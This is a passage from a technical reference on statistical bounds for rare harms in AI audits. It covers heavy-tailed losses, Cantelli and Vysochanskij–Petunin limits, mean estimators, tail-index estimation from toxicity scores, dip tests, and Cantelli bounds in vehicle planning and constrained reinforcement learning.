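Now let α be 1.5. The mean loss is 3, but the variance is infinite, so neither Cantelli's inequality nor VP gives any limit below 100%. The formulas still produce a misleading answer if we use the sample variance, because, as Taleb points out, every sample is finite and therefore has finite moments.

The sample standard deviation grows with the audit size n, in the long run roughly as n^(1/6), because the sum of the squared losses grows as n^(4/3) instead of n. Dividing that sum by n leaves n^(1/3), and the square root is n^(1/6). In half of all audits of 1,000 conversations, no loss exceeds 128, and the sample variance across those audits averages 23. In half of all audits of a million conversations, no loss exceeds about 12,800, and the sample variance averages 327.

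Suppose the severe level is a loss of 1,000, which has a true probability of 0.0032%. The smaller audit has a sample variance of 23, which gives a plug-in Cantelli limit of 0.0024% and a VP limit of 0.0010%, both below the true probability. The larger audit of the same chatbot has a sample variance of 327, which gives a Cantelli limit of 0.033%, fourteen times as high. With still more data the limit would climb towards 100%, so it depends on the size of the audit as much as on the chatbot.

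For any one audit, the plug-in bound is also too low once the severe level is high enough, because the bound falls as the inverse square of the loss while the true probability falls only as the inverse power 1.5. With a sample variance of 23, the Cantelli bound is below the true probability for losses above about 560, and the VP bound is below it for losses above about 120. When α is above 2, bounds computed from the true moments do not have this problem, because the true probability eventually falls faster than either bound.

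An auditor may not notice that the variance is infinite, because a run of small losses is poor evidence of a light tail. One enormous loss, however, is good evidence of a heavy tail. Taleb gives the example of the Argentine stock market, where a single day in August 2019 showed the tail to be heavier than all the earlier data had suggested. An auditor can estimate ξ from the largest scores, but that estimate also depends on which extremes happened to be in the sample.

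Real losses have finite variance because they cannot exceed the amount of money in existence, but this helps very little. Suppose the smallest loss is $1, α is 1.5, and the distribution is capped at $100 trillion. The true standard deviation is then about $6,300, while a typical audit of 1,000 conversations would give an estimate of about $5. With the true value, Cantelli's upper limit on the probability of a loss of $1,000 or more is 98%.

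### Bounds from lower moments

If the mean is finite, Markov's inequality still holds. In the example with α = 1.5, it gives an upper bound of 3/1,000, or 0.30%, on the probability of a loss of 1,000 or more. This bound is valid, but it is about a hundred times the true probability.

The halved Markov limit for densities that fall from 0 also applies when the mode is elsewhere, if the auditor measures distances from the mode. Let d be the average distance from the mode and v the distance from the mode to the severe level. *A Markovian Gauß Inequality for Asymmetric Deviations from the Mode* (Klaassen, 2023) proves that the probability of a harm lying v or more from the mode is at most d/(2v) if v ≥ d, and at most 1 − v/(2d) if v < d.

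The same idea works with other powers. Let D be the distance from the mode and let r be any positive power for which the average of D^r is finite. Then

P(D ≥ v) ≤ (r/(r + 1))^r · (average of D^r)/v^r.

*Proof.* By Khintchine's result, it is enough to check the case where D is uniform between 0 and c. The average of D^r is then c^r/(r + 1), and the probability that D exceeds v is 1 − v/c if c is larger than v. The ratio of that probability to the average is largest at c = (r + 1)v/r, where it equals (r/(r + 1))^r/v^r. Averaging over c gives the result.

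With r = 1 the factor is 1/2, and with r = 2 it is 4/9, as in Gauss's inequality. Statisticians call the general version the Gauss–Winkler or Camp–Meidell inequality. Ion and colleagues credit versions of it to Camp (1922), Meidell (1922) and Theil (1949).

The power r can be a fraction, which matters for heavy tails. When α is 1.5, the average of X² is infinite but the average of X^(4/3) is 9. Markov's inequality applied to X^(4/3) then shows that the probability of X being at least 1,000 is at most 9/1,000^(4/3), or 0.09%.

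| What the auditor knows | Limit for losses of 1,000 or more |
|---|---|
| The mean | 0.30% |
| The average distance from the mode, and that there is one peak | 0.10% |
| The average of X^(4/3) | 0.090% |
| The average of D^(4/3), and that there is one peak | 0.036% |
| The exact distribution | 0.0032% |

Raising the power r lowers the limit until r gets close to α, where the average becomes so large that the limit rises again. The best power therefore depends on α, and an auditor who chose a power above α would again be trying to estimate an infinite average.

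### Estimating the mean of heavy-tailed losses

All of these limits are calculated from true averages, and a sample mean is also an unreliable estimate of the true mean when the variance is infinite. When α = 1.5, the sample mean's typical error shrinks only as n^(−1/3), and in large audits the sample mean is below the true mean about two thirds of the time.

The median-of-means estimator reduces the influence of extreme scores. The auditor splits the sample at random into equal blocks, computes the mean of each block and reports the median of those means. A single gigantic loss can ruin only one block. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a short proof that this works when the variance is finite:

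1. In a block of b scores, the block mean has standard deviation σ/√b. By Chebyshev's inequality, it lies within 2σ/√b of the true mean with probability at least 3/4.
2. The median can be further away than that only if at least half of the blocks are.
3. With K independent blocks, the chance of this is at most e^(−K/8). Choosing K = 8·ln(1/δ), rounded up, makes it at most δ.

The error is therefore at most about σ√(32·ln(1/δ)/n) with confidence 1 − δ. For the ordinary sample mean, Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of σ/√(nδ). With 1,000 conversations and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 0.67σ for median-of-means and 32σ for the sample mean. At 95% confidence, the sample mean has the smaller bound, at 0.14σ compared with 0.31σ for median-of-means. Median-of-means has the smaller bound only above roughly 99.4% confidence.

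Both guarantees contain the standard deviation, σ. The auditor can compute the estimate without knowing σ, but needs it to say how far off the estimate could be.

Lugosi and Mendelson also give a version for infinite variance. Suppose that the average of |X − μ|^p is finite for some p above 1 and at most 2, and call this average M. With about 8·ln(2/δ) blocks, the error is at most

8·(12·M^(1/(p−1))·ln(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p)

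with confidence 1 − δ. In the example with α = 1.5, taking p = 4/3 gives M ≈ 7.6. For 1,000 conversations and 95% confidence, the guaranteed error is about 16, on a true mean of 3. The constants are probably generous, but no estimator could bring the figure below about 1.1 for every distribution with the same M.

Median-of-means also tends to underestimate average harm. The rare large losses that raise the average land in only a few blocks, so most block means fall below the true mean. If each of 30 block means has a two-thirds chance of being too low, their median is too low in more than nine audits out of ten. This is a drawback for auditors, who worry more about underestimating harm than about the very high estimates that median-of-means protects against.

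### One-sided results for harms that are never negative

Recent one-sided theorems address the auditor's worry directly. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, extend a result that Aminian proved for averages earlier in 2026. For independent scores that are never negative, let M now be the average of X^p, with p above 1 and at most 2, and let m be the sample mean. With confidence 1 − δ,

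μ ≤ m + M^(1/p)·(p·ln(1/δ)/((p − 1)n))^((p−1)/p).

*Proof.* For averages, the argument is short.

1. For every u ≥ 0, e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u^p/p.
2. Put u = βX for some β > 0 and take averages. The average of e^(−βX) is at most 1 − βμ + β^p·M/p, and therefore at most exp(−βμ + β^p·M/p).
3. Multiply over the n independent scores and apply Markov's inequality. The chance that the sample mean falls t or more below μ is at most exp(n(−βt + β^p·M/p)).
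4. Choose β = (t/M)^(1/(p−1)), which makes this smallest, set the result equal to δ and solve for t.

The heavy tail is not a problem here because e^(−βX) lies between 0 and 1 however large the loss is. There is no equally good guarantee in the other direction, because one extreme loss can push the sample mean far above the true mean. Eshima and colleagues call this the "big-jump phenomenon".

In the example with α = 1.5 and p = 4/3, M is 9. For 1,000 conversations, the theorem implies that the true mean is at most 1.7 above the sample mean, compared with 16 for median-of-means. If the sample mean is 3, Markov's inequality then implies that the probability of a conversation causing a loss of 1,000 or more is at most 0.47%.

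But an auditor who knew that M is 9 would not need the sample, because Markov's inequality applied to X^(4/3) already gave a bound of 0.09%. An auditor who did not know M could get a bound of 0.30% from a clean audit by counting. The one-sided theorem is useful for limiting the average loss, which counting cannot do, but much less useful for limiting how often a severe loss occurs.

### What capping restores and what it discards

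An auditor can always make the variance finite by choosing a maximum H and recording every loss above H as H. These capped scores lie between 0 and H, so their variance is at most H²/4. Confidence limits for bounded scores, such as those of Maurer and Pontil, then apply.

Capping losses at H does not change the probability of reaching a severe level s as long as H is at least s, because a loss reaches s exactly when the capped loss does. H = s is therefore the natural choice for Cantelli's inequality. In the example with α = 1.5, a cap of 1,000 gives a mean of 2.94 and a standard deviation of 10.7, so Cantelli's upper limit on the probability of a loss of 1,000 or more is 0.012%. This is lower than any of the limits from lower moments and less than four times the true probability.

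That figure again uses the true mean and variance. If we use confidence limits instead, a typical clean audit of 1,000 conversations, with a sample mean of 2.7 and a sample variance of 23, gives about 0.76%, compared with 0.30% from counting.

The VP inequality no longer applies either, because every loss above the cap now sits at H, which gives the distribution a point mass there in addition to its original peak. Deleting the large losses would avoid the second peak, but it would also remove the severe harms that the auditor wants to count. Hammouda and colleagues point out more generally that rare legitimate values may look like outliers, and that removing them changes the quantity being estimated.

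Capping discards all information about severity above the cap. With H = $1,000, a loss of $1,000 and a loss of a billion dollars are both recorded as $1,000, so the capped data cannot give a tighter bound on the probability of losing at least some larger amount than on the probability of losing at least $1,000. The share of the mean loss that the cap removes depends on the distribution. For the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum of $1, a cap of $1,000 removes about 2% of the mean. For the chatbot that loses a million dollars once in 100,000 conversations and nothing otherwise, the same cap lowers the mean from $10 to one cent.

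The auditor needs another assumption to bound the part of the mean that capping removes. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2024) uses truncation to obtain guarantees for the average of heavy-tailed losses, assuming a bound on the p-th moment. If the average of X^p is at most M, capping at H removes at most M/H^(p−1) from the mean. With p = 4/3, M = 9 and a cap of 1,000, this bound is 0.9, while the true value is 0.06.

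*Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, 2026) replaces the moment bound with an assumption about how much a rare event can contribute to the mean. It studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and must not give up on one whose rare large payoffs have yet to appear. The method discards the largest deviations and adds an allowance for the missing part of the mean. The allowance is adequate if the contribution to the mean from an event of probability q is at most a fixed multiple of √q times the spread of the remaining values.

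For the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the largest 0.1% of losses contribute about 0.30 to the mean, roughly twice this yardstick. In the million-dollar example, if the ordinary losses have a standard deviation of $3, the rare loss contributes about $10, roughly a thousand times the yardstick. Do and Nguyen have to give their learner the multiple in advance, and they prove that no learner without it can perform as well across all possible multiples.

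## Measured scores and losses: is there one peak?

The Vysochanskij–Petunin (VP) inequality requires a distribution with a single peak, and few published measurements show whether harm scores have one. The most informative are a 2026 study of toxicity scores from four language models, which set out to measure how heavy the tails are, and the stock returns on which Mercadier and Strobel tried their one-sided VP bound. (Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

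### Estimating a tail index from toxicity scores

In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) examined whether the tail index ξ can distinguish language models that are equally toxic both on average and in their worst tenth of outputs. Four open-weight models from 2024, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection for provoking toxic text. The Detoxify classifier then gave each completion a probability of being toxic, which serves as a harm score between 0 and 1.

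To estimate ξ, one picks a high threshold, keeps only the scores above it, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. Under that distribution, the probability that an excess is larger than y is

(1 + ξy/b)^(−1/ξ),

where b sets the scale. A positive ξ gives a power law, a ξ of 0 gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that stops at a maximum. With N scores above the threshold, the standard error of the estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√N.

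Zhou fixed five checks before the main runs. A pair of models had to pass all of them:

- Their average scores are practically equal.
- The averages of their worst tenths are practically equal.
- Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
- The generalised Pareto distribution fits both sets of excesses, according to the Anderson–Darling test.
- Moving the threshold by two percentage points either way changes neither estimate of ξ by 0.05 or more.

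If the two values of ξ then differed by more than 0.10 and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, the pair would count as having different tails.

| Model | ξ from raw scores, top 5% | Fit | ξ from logit scores, top 1% | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.907 | Passes | −0.004 | Passes |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.976 | Fails | −0.055 | Passes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.934 | Fails | −0.099 | Passes |
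| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.210 | Fails | −0.179 | Passes |

Taken literally, the raw estimates would mean that all four models have scores with infinite variance, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1. Zhou attributes the estimates to Detoxify's scores piling up just below 1. A pile-up at the maximum pushes the estimate towards −1. This explains why Mistral-Nemo's raw estimate went from 1.21 to −1.01 when the threshold rose from the top 5% to the top 1%, but it is a poor explanation for values near +1.

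A more likely reason for the positive values is that most scores are tiny. In a pilot run, the worst tenth of Qwen's scores averaged about 0.02, and the top of the scale is about fifty times higher. Over most of that range, the scores can look like they follow a power law.

To fix this, Zhou took the logit of the scores, log(s/(1 − s)), which maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. On that scale, the estimates were near or below 0 and every fit passed. The upper confidence limits were all at most 0.11, well below 1/2, where the variance becomes infinite. So a finite variance looks plausible for the logit scores too.

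The study also shows how easily an estimated tail index can mislead. The pilot used 2,000 prompts and compared Qwen with a copy of itself whose inputs carried added noise. The two estimates were 0.69 and 0.97, a difference of 0.28, and the fit test passed. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot had only 100 scores above the threshold, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, roughly as large as the difference itself.

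The results also depended on the choice of threshold. Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds on the logit scale. At exactly one threshold, the top 3%, one pair met every condition except stability, with a difference of 0.139. It failed the stability check because Qwen's estimate moved by more than 0.05 when the threshold shifted. An analyst who had looked only at the top 3% could have published the difference as a finding.

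No pair passed. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B were close enough in both averages to compare, and they differed by 0.095 with overlapping intervals. This is only weak evidence that their tails are alike. In simulations with about 1,500 scores above the threshold, the two final criteria detected a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time. The headline comparison used the top 1% of 30,000 scores, which is only 300, fewer than the 500 that the study's third check requires. The stability check also cannot run in full there, because no threshold lies two percentage points above the 99th percentile.

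Zhou also rescored all the completions by how improbable they were under Qwen, including Qwen's own completions and those of the other three models. This score has no maximum, but the generalised Pareto distribution still did not fit any model's scores at any of the three thresholds tried. The highest scores came from stray computer code, website boilerplate and end-of-text debris, which have little in common with ordinary prose. Scores from such a mixture of text can easily have more than one peak, though Zhou did not test for that.

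### A second concentration near 1

Zhou was not looking for peaks, but two of the paper's figures bear on them. Of the top 1% of Mistral-Nemo's raw scores, 14% were above 0.9 and 9% were above 0.95. The top 1% is 300 of the 30,000 scores, so about 15 scores fell between 0.9 and 0.95 and about 27 between 0.95 and 1. Since the great majority of scores are close to 0, a distribution with one peak would not rise again before 1, but here the count nearly doubles from the first interval to the second.

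The numbers are small enough for this to be luck. If the density did not rise between 0.9 and 1, each of the 42 scores would have at most an even chance of landing in the upper half of that interval, and the probability of 27 or more landing there would be at most 4.4%. Because the published percentages are rounded, the correct bound could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. The bound also makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because Zhou reported these cut-offs after noticing a pile-up, and for only one of four models.

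If the density only fell as scores rose, every strip of width 0.05 between the threshold and 0.95 would also hold at least 9% of the top 1% of scores. At most eleven strips can each hold that much, so the whole top 1% would lie above about 0.44 and average at least 0.72. Other figures in the paper suggest a lower average. The worst tenth of Qwen's scores averaged 0.021 in the pilot, and Mistral-Nemo's worst tenth averaged at most 2.8 times as much as Qwen's in the main run, which gives at most about 0.058. The top 1% makes up a tenth of the worst tenth, so its average can be at most about 0.58.

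A falling density with that average would put at most about 6% of the top 1% above 0.95, which is 18 scores rather than the 27 observed. Chance would produce 27 or more about 2% of the time. The main weakness of this comparison is that the pilot average comes from only 200 scores.

Together, these few summary figures are moderate evidence that the raw scores of one model, under one classifier, have a second peak. A histogram of the 30,000 scores could settle most of the question.

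The peak may also reflect how Detoxify assigns scores more than how harmful the outputs are. Zhou prints three completions that scored above 0.995: a violent threat in a piece of fiction, a football supporter's rant, and a quoted quarrel among passengers. A person would hardly call these equally severe, but their scores differ by less than 0.003. Once a classifier rates a text as almost certainly toxic, the score can barely rise further, so outputs of very different severity cluster just below 1.

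A second peak voids the VP guarantee whatever its origin, though the computed limit may still hold. About 0.14% of Mistral-Nemo's scores were above 0.9, so the VP limit at 0.9 fails only if it is lower than that, which requires a standard deviation below about 0.05. The paper's figures put the standard deviation somewhere between 0.03 and 0.09, so we can't tell whether the limit holds. Cantelli's limit holds in any case, but it is 9/4 times as high.

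### The number of peaks depends on the scale

Converting scores to logits keeps the outputs in the same order, so the share at or above the severe level stays the same, but the conversion changes nearly everything else that goes into the two bounds.

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot's scores s have odds, s/(1 − s), that are never below 0.001 and are at least x with probability 0.001/x. The density of the raw scores is then proportional to 1/s², which falls from the lowest score to 1. The logits have an exponential distribution, whose density also falls. Each scale therefore has a single peak, and both inequalities apply on either one. The severe level is again 0.9, and the true probability that an output reaches it is 0.011%.

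| Scale | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance to the severe level, in standard deviations | Cantelli | One-sided VP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.0069 | 0.031 | 29 | 0.12% | 0.053% |
| Logit | −5.9 | 1.0 | 8.1 | 1.5% | 0.67% |

All four limits are correct, but the logit scale makes them more than twelve times as high. Logits also have no maximum, so confidence limits that need a known range, such as Maurer and Pontil's, no longer apply. A score of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite logit.

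A small change to the example produces a second peak on one scale only. Let the odds be at least x with probability (0.001/x)^a, for some positive power a. The logits are still exponential, with one peak. The density of the raw scores is now proportional to

s^(−a−1) · (1 − s)^(a−1).

If a is 1 or more, this density keeps falling as s approaches 1. If a is less than 1, it rises again beyond s = (1 + a)/2. With a = 0.8, for instance, the density of the raw scores rises again above 0.9, where Mistral-Nemo's scores cluster. An auditor could apply VP to this chatbot's logits but not to its raw scores.

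Any continuous distribution has a single peak on some scale. Replacing each score with the share of all outputs that score lower gives a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, however many peaks the original had. This doesn't help bound rare harms, because on that scale the severe level is never more than √3 standard deviations above the mean, so the VP limit can't go below 1/9, or about 11%.

An auditor who knows the true mean and variance on each scale, and knows that the scores have one peak on each, can safely try several scales and report the lowest limit, because every limit is valid. Doing so is dangerous when the mean and variance are estimated from the sample. Suppose the top score in a clean audit is 0.5. The auditor could then adopt a scale that records every score up to 0.5 as 0 and rises from there to 1. The sample mean and variance on the new scale would both be 0, and so would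 the plug-in bound, whatever the chatbot does in use. Searching through logarithms, square roots and logits for the "best-behaved" histogram creates a milder form of the same problem, because it tends to favour scales on which the sample happens to show little of the tail.

Auditors therefore have to record the scale, and their reason for choosing it, before they receive the scores. Money lost or the number of people affected would be a better basis for the scale than a classifier's output.

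Zhou's study shows how reasonable a later change can look. The original plan was to use raw scores and the top 5%. Zhou switched to logits after the fits failed, and then to the top 1% because it was the only threshold where all four fits passed. Zhou points out that both changes made a negative result more likely, so they don't undermine it. Zhou also concedes that, after a near miss in the other direction, a series of decisions that looked just as principled could produce a false discovery.

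### What the dip test can detect

An auditor who has fixed the scale might hope to test for a single peak. The usual method is the dip test from Hartigan and Hartigan's *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (1985). It uses the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of outputs at or below each score. For a unimodal distribution, this curve bends upward until the mode and downward after it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the sample's curve and the closest unimodal curve. According to the MIT course notes *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2012), the dip is never more than 1/4, and two tight clusters of equal size give roughly that value.

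The test checks whether a dip is too large to be due to chance by comparing it with the dips of samples from a uniform distribution. The uniform has one long flat top and is about as close to having two peaks as a unimodal distribution can be. Sources disagree on whether it is exactly the hardest case in large samples. The Hartigans say in their abstract that it is, the MIT notes treat this as a conjecture, and Mächler writes in *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations* that it is "not quite" so. The critical values come from simulation. According to MIT's *Comments on the Unadjusted Dip Test Quantile Table* (2012), Mächler drew 1,000,001 uniform samples of each size, enough to fix the 5% error rate to within about 0.04 percentage points.

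A large dip is evidence against a single peak, but a small dip is much weaker evidence for one, because unimodality is the test's null hypothesis. R Documentation's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality* suggests that, in medical language, one would call it a "Test for Multimodality". In an example with 63 observations, Mächler gets a p-value of 8.7% and concludes only that there is not enough evidence against unimodality.

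When harms are rare, a second peak is hard to detect because it produces only a small dip. If the peak holds a share ε of all outputs and the rest have a unimodal distribution, the dip of the whole distribution is at most ε/2.

*Proof.* Let F be the cumulative distribution of all the scores, G that of the unimodal part and H that of the second peak, so that F = (1 − ε)G + εH. The distance between F and G is ε·|H − G|, which is at most ε, so the dip is at most ε. We can halve this bound by comparing F with (1 − ε)G + εK instead of G, where K is a very wide uniform distribution centred on the mode of G. This mixture is still unimodal, and its distance from F is ε·|H − K|. Over the range of possible scores, K is almost exactly 1/2 and H lies between 0 and 1, so this distance, and therefore the dip, is at most ε/2 in the limit as K widens.

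The next table compares this with the 5% critical values listed in the software library ClustPy. The last column gives the smallest second peak that could reach the critical value without any contribution from sampling noise.

| Sample size | Critical value of the dip | Smallest second peak that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0169 | 3.4% of outputs |
| 5,000 | 0.00765 | 1.5% |
| 20,000 | 0.00384 | 0.77% |
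| 72,000 | 0.00203 | 0.41% |

For larger samples, MIT's *Dip Handout II* (2015) approximates the critical value as (0.5459 − 0.3381/√n)/√n. A second peak that holds one output in 1,000 produces a dip of at most 0.0005, and the critical value falls that low only when n reaches about 1.2 million. An audit of 1,000 outputs is therefore far too small to detect such a peak. If all 1,000 scores are clean, the counting bound rules out harms more common than 0.30% at 95% confidence, while the dip test would usually miss a cluster ten times as large.

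Mistral-Nemo's scores are another example. If the second peak consists of the 42 scores above 0.9, it can add at most 0.0007 to the dip. The critical value for 30,000 scores is about 0.0031, so the dip test would almost certainly have missed the peak. The cruder comparison of two neighbouring intervals was more sensitive because it used only the scores in that region. An auditor worried about a cluster of severe harms should also compare intervals there, and should choose them in advance.

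Rounded scores cause the opposite error. The MIT notes prove that the dip is at least half the share of the second most common score. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 outputs in steps of 0.01, and the second most common score accounts for 4% of them. The dip is then at least 0.02, and the test rejects a single peak even if the histogram has only one hump. Spreading each score evenly over its step, as for the VP bound, prevents this error.

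### Stock returns

Mercadier and Strobel ran the dip test on the stock returns of 1,748 firms in 44 mainly developed countries, from 1991 to early 2020. At the 5% level, it rejected the hypothesis of a single peak in 4% of cases, while a test for a normal distribution rejected normality in 46%. They take this as support for the view that, in finance, a single peak is a less controversial assumption than normality.

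That is a fair comparison with the normal distribution but limited evidence for a single peak. They report the result "at the quarterly level". If each test used one quarter of daily returns, it had about 63 observations, and the critical value at that size is about 0.063. A second peak would have to contain about an eighth of the days to reach that value. One would expect a rejection rate of 4% both if every firm's returns had one peak and if many had a small second cluster of very bad days.

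In another test, Mercadier and Strobel applied the one-sided VP bound to Value-at-Risk, bankers' term for the loss that an investment exceeds with a given small probability, here 1%. The bound limits this loss to 6.59 standard deviations when the mean is about zero. Using daily returns from 1978 to 2020, they compared, for every firm and every day, the worst 1% of losses in the previous 60 days with 6.59 times the standard deviation of the same 60 days. They repeated this with 260-day windows. The observed loss never exceeded the bound in 10,964,478 comparisons with 60-day windows and 10,614,878 with 260-day windows.

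The data could hardly have breached the Vysochanskij–Petunin bound, because the quantile and the standard deviation came from the same window. Cantelli's inequality holds for any list of numbers, so whatever the market does, no more than 2.25% of the days in a window can lie 6.59 or more standard deviations above the window's mean. A breach requires about 1% of the days to lie that far out, so it could occur only if the share was between about 1% and 2.25%.

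For 60 days the band nearly vanishes. No day can lie more than √59, or about 7.7, standard deviations from the mean of its own window. At most one day can lie beyond 6.59, and it would have to account for at least 72% of the window's variance. Even that day may not produce a breach, because standard software computes the 1% quantile of 60 numbers by interpolating between the worst and the second worst. The interpolated value cannot be more than about 5.4 standard deviations above the mean, so under that rule the 60-day windows were certain to have zero breaches.

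A breach is possible in the 260-day windows. With the same kind of interpolation, it requires at least three days beyond 6.59 standard deviations, which together would supply half of the year's variance. No breach occurred, which provides some information about stock markets, though not much. The number of comparisons exaggerates the strength of this evidence, because each window shares all but one of its days with the next. Without overlap there would be about 41,000 windows, and even those would not be independent, because a market crash hits many firms at once.

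A harder test would take the standard deviation from one window and see how often the following day's loss exceeds 6.59 times that value. An auditor faces the same problem, because the outputs that matter are outside the sample. The one-sided inequality for the next output, computed from sample moments, limits the probability to at most 3.3% after 60 observations and 2.3% after 260. Both figures are higher than the plug-in bound of 1%.

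Mercadier and Strobel apply their bound to bank capital rules. Under the Basel rules of 2009, a bank that measures market risk with its own model must multiply its average Value-at-Risk by at least 3, and usually by 3 to 4, to work out how much capital to hold. In 2015, Barrieu and Scandolo proposed as a rationale that, if the bank's model assumes normal losses, the multiplier should be large enough to cover the worst distribution with the same mean and variance. Cantelli's inequality then gives a factor of 4.28 for a 1% tail probability and 2.65 for 5%. If the loss distribution has a single peak, the factors fall to 2.83 and 1.71, and Mercadier and Strobel suggest that one could argue for a range of 2 to 3 instead.

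The lower end of that range, a multiplier of 2, does not follow at the 1% level because it is well below 2.83. The whole reduction also depends on the losses having a single peak. If a bank set aside 6.59 standard deviations and its losses had a second, distant cluster, the chance of a larger loss could be 2.25% instead of 1%, even if the standard deviation were known exactly.

*New bounds for tail risk measures* (Carnero, León and Ñíguez, 2025) extends this approach by adding skewness and kurtosis to the mean and variance. For the stocks in the S&P 100, this gives tighter multipliers and lower capital requirements. The reduction in capital comes from using skewness and kurtosis, which a bank has to estimate from the same price history.

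## Experiments that use Cantelli's bound in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers mostly put Cantelli's inequality inside an algorithm instead of using it to report a limit. A program that plans a route or trains an agent needs a risk estimate that it can compute quickly and improve in small steps, and Cantelli's formula provides one from two moments. In work on self-driving cars, the moments come from a prediction model. In a training method called Canary they come from the agent's own attempts, and in a method for prediction sets from test data. (Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

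### Collision risk

*Fast Risk Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Learned Models of Agent Futures* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) bounds the probability that another vehicle comes too close to a self-driving car's planned path.

1. A neural network predicts the other driver's acceleration and steering as probability distributions.
2. The equations of motion turn these into the mean and covariance of the other vehicle's position at each time step.
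3. Cantelli's inequality limits the probability that this position falls inside an ellipse around the self-driving car.

For the third step, they enclosed the ellipse in a twelve-sided polygon. The other vehicle is inside the polygon only if it is on the inner side of every edge, so the lowest of the twelve Cantelli bounds is a valid upper bound on the probability that the vehicle is inside.

Over 50 scenarios, this method took an average of 80 milliseconds per path, compared with 140 seconds for a simulation with a million samples. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 1.6 metres in 80 milliseconds and 2.8 kilometres in 140 seconds. But the method overstated the risk by an average of 1.2 percentage points at the worst point on each path. In a separate test, using fourth and sixth moments gave much tighter bounds, especially in the tails, and took a few milliseconds longer.

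An error of 1.2 points is large compared with the collision risks allowed in trajectory planning. Wang, Jasour and Williams (2020), in *Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty*, used the one-sided VP bound to test collision limits of 0.05% and 0.075% per time step. In a simulated U-turn, their planner took wider and slower turns than a version that avoided only the other vehicle's average predicted position. Each plan took 12.9 milliseconds to compute. Wang and colleagues warn that such general bounds can be too conservative. To guarantee 0.05% with VP, the mean of the scaled squared distance between the vehicles has to be 30 standard deviations from the collision threshold. That guarantee covers only one time step, and over the 50 steps of a five-second plan the limits add up to 2.5% for each other vehicle.

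Wang, Jasour and Williams also consider predictions of another driver's position that mix several manoeuvres, such as turning or going straight on. They prove that bounding each manoeuvre separately and averaging the limits, weighted by probability, never gives a higher limit than applying the same formula to the whole mixture, and almost always gives a lower one. Because the mixture can have several peaks, VP may apply to each manoeuvre even when it does not apply to the mixture. Auditors could use the same result.

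In the example audit, suppose that 90% of conversations have a mean score of 0.07, the other 10% have a mean of 0.37, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.044. The overall mean and standard deviation are both still 0.10. Cantelli's limit for scores of 0.9 or more falls from 1.5% to 0.31%, and VP lowers it to 0.14% if each group has a single peak. But the auditor would need to know each group's mean and variance, which takes more data than knowing the overall ones.

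Later papers on planning extended the method. *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Arbitrarily Disturbed LTI Systems* (2023) uses the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin bound to keep several vehicles apart. *Convex Risk Bounded Continuous-Time Trajectory Planning and Tube Design* (2023) applies Cantelli's inequality to irregular obstacles described by polynomials. For a polynomial of degree d, the planner needs moments of the uncertain quantities up to order 2d.

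Priore and Oishi divide a total risk allowance among all the constraints on a manoeuvre. With n samples, their bound on the risk of violating a constraint can't go below 1/(n+1), so the sample size limits the number of constraints. Their satellite test used 2,073 samples, which would allow at most 103 constraints under a total allowance of 5%.

The two experiments on cars test the mathematics more than safety on the road. Wang, Huang and colleagues checked their bounds against simulated draws from the same predicted distributions they used to compute the bounds. If the neural network assigns zero probability to a driver running a red light, neither the bound nor the simulation will include that risk.

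### How Canary limits total cost

In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess use Cantelli's inequality in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Each attempt, called an episode, also has a total cost C. Their method, Canary, aims to keep the probability that C exceeds a limit ℓ at or below ε, which is 2% in the main experiments. If μ and σ² are the mean and variance of C, Cantelli's inequality guarantees this whenever

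(1/ε − 1)·σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)² and μ ≤ ℓ.

For ε = 2%, the factor on the left is 49, so the limit must be at least seven standard deviations above the mean cost.

The direct alternative, counting the episodes that exceed the limit, treats an episode just under the limit the same as one with no cost, so the agent learns nothing from the difference. In Cantelli's formula, any change in an episode's cost changes the estimated mean or variance, so the agent gets a signal before it breaks the limit.

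The variance depends on the average of C², which a training algorithm has to divide among individual actions. If the agent has already accumulated a cost of y and its next action costs c, the squared total grows by c² + 2yc. Canary assigns that amount to the action and includes y in the agent's input. An action that costs 1 adds 1 to the squared total at the start of an episode, but 21 after the agent has accumulated a cost of 10.

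Counting also uses the data inefficiently. In 1,000 episodes with a violation rate of 1%, only about 10 episodes contribute to the count. Another common method limits the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes, so it uses about 20. Every episode with a cost above zero contributes to the two moments in Cantelli's formula, and that may be all 1,000. Tangri and Calliess prove, under several assumptions about the costs, that each method's squared relative error is inversely proportional to the number of episodes it uses. Their measurements in one environment agree with this result. As ε approached zero, the error grew for counting and CVaR but stayed flat for Cantelli's formula.

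### Violation rates and lost reward

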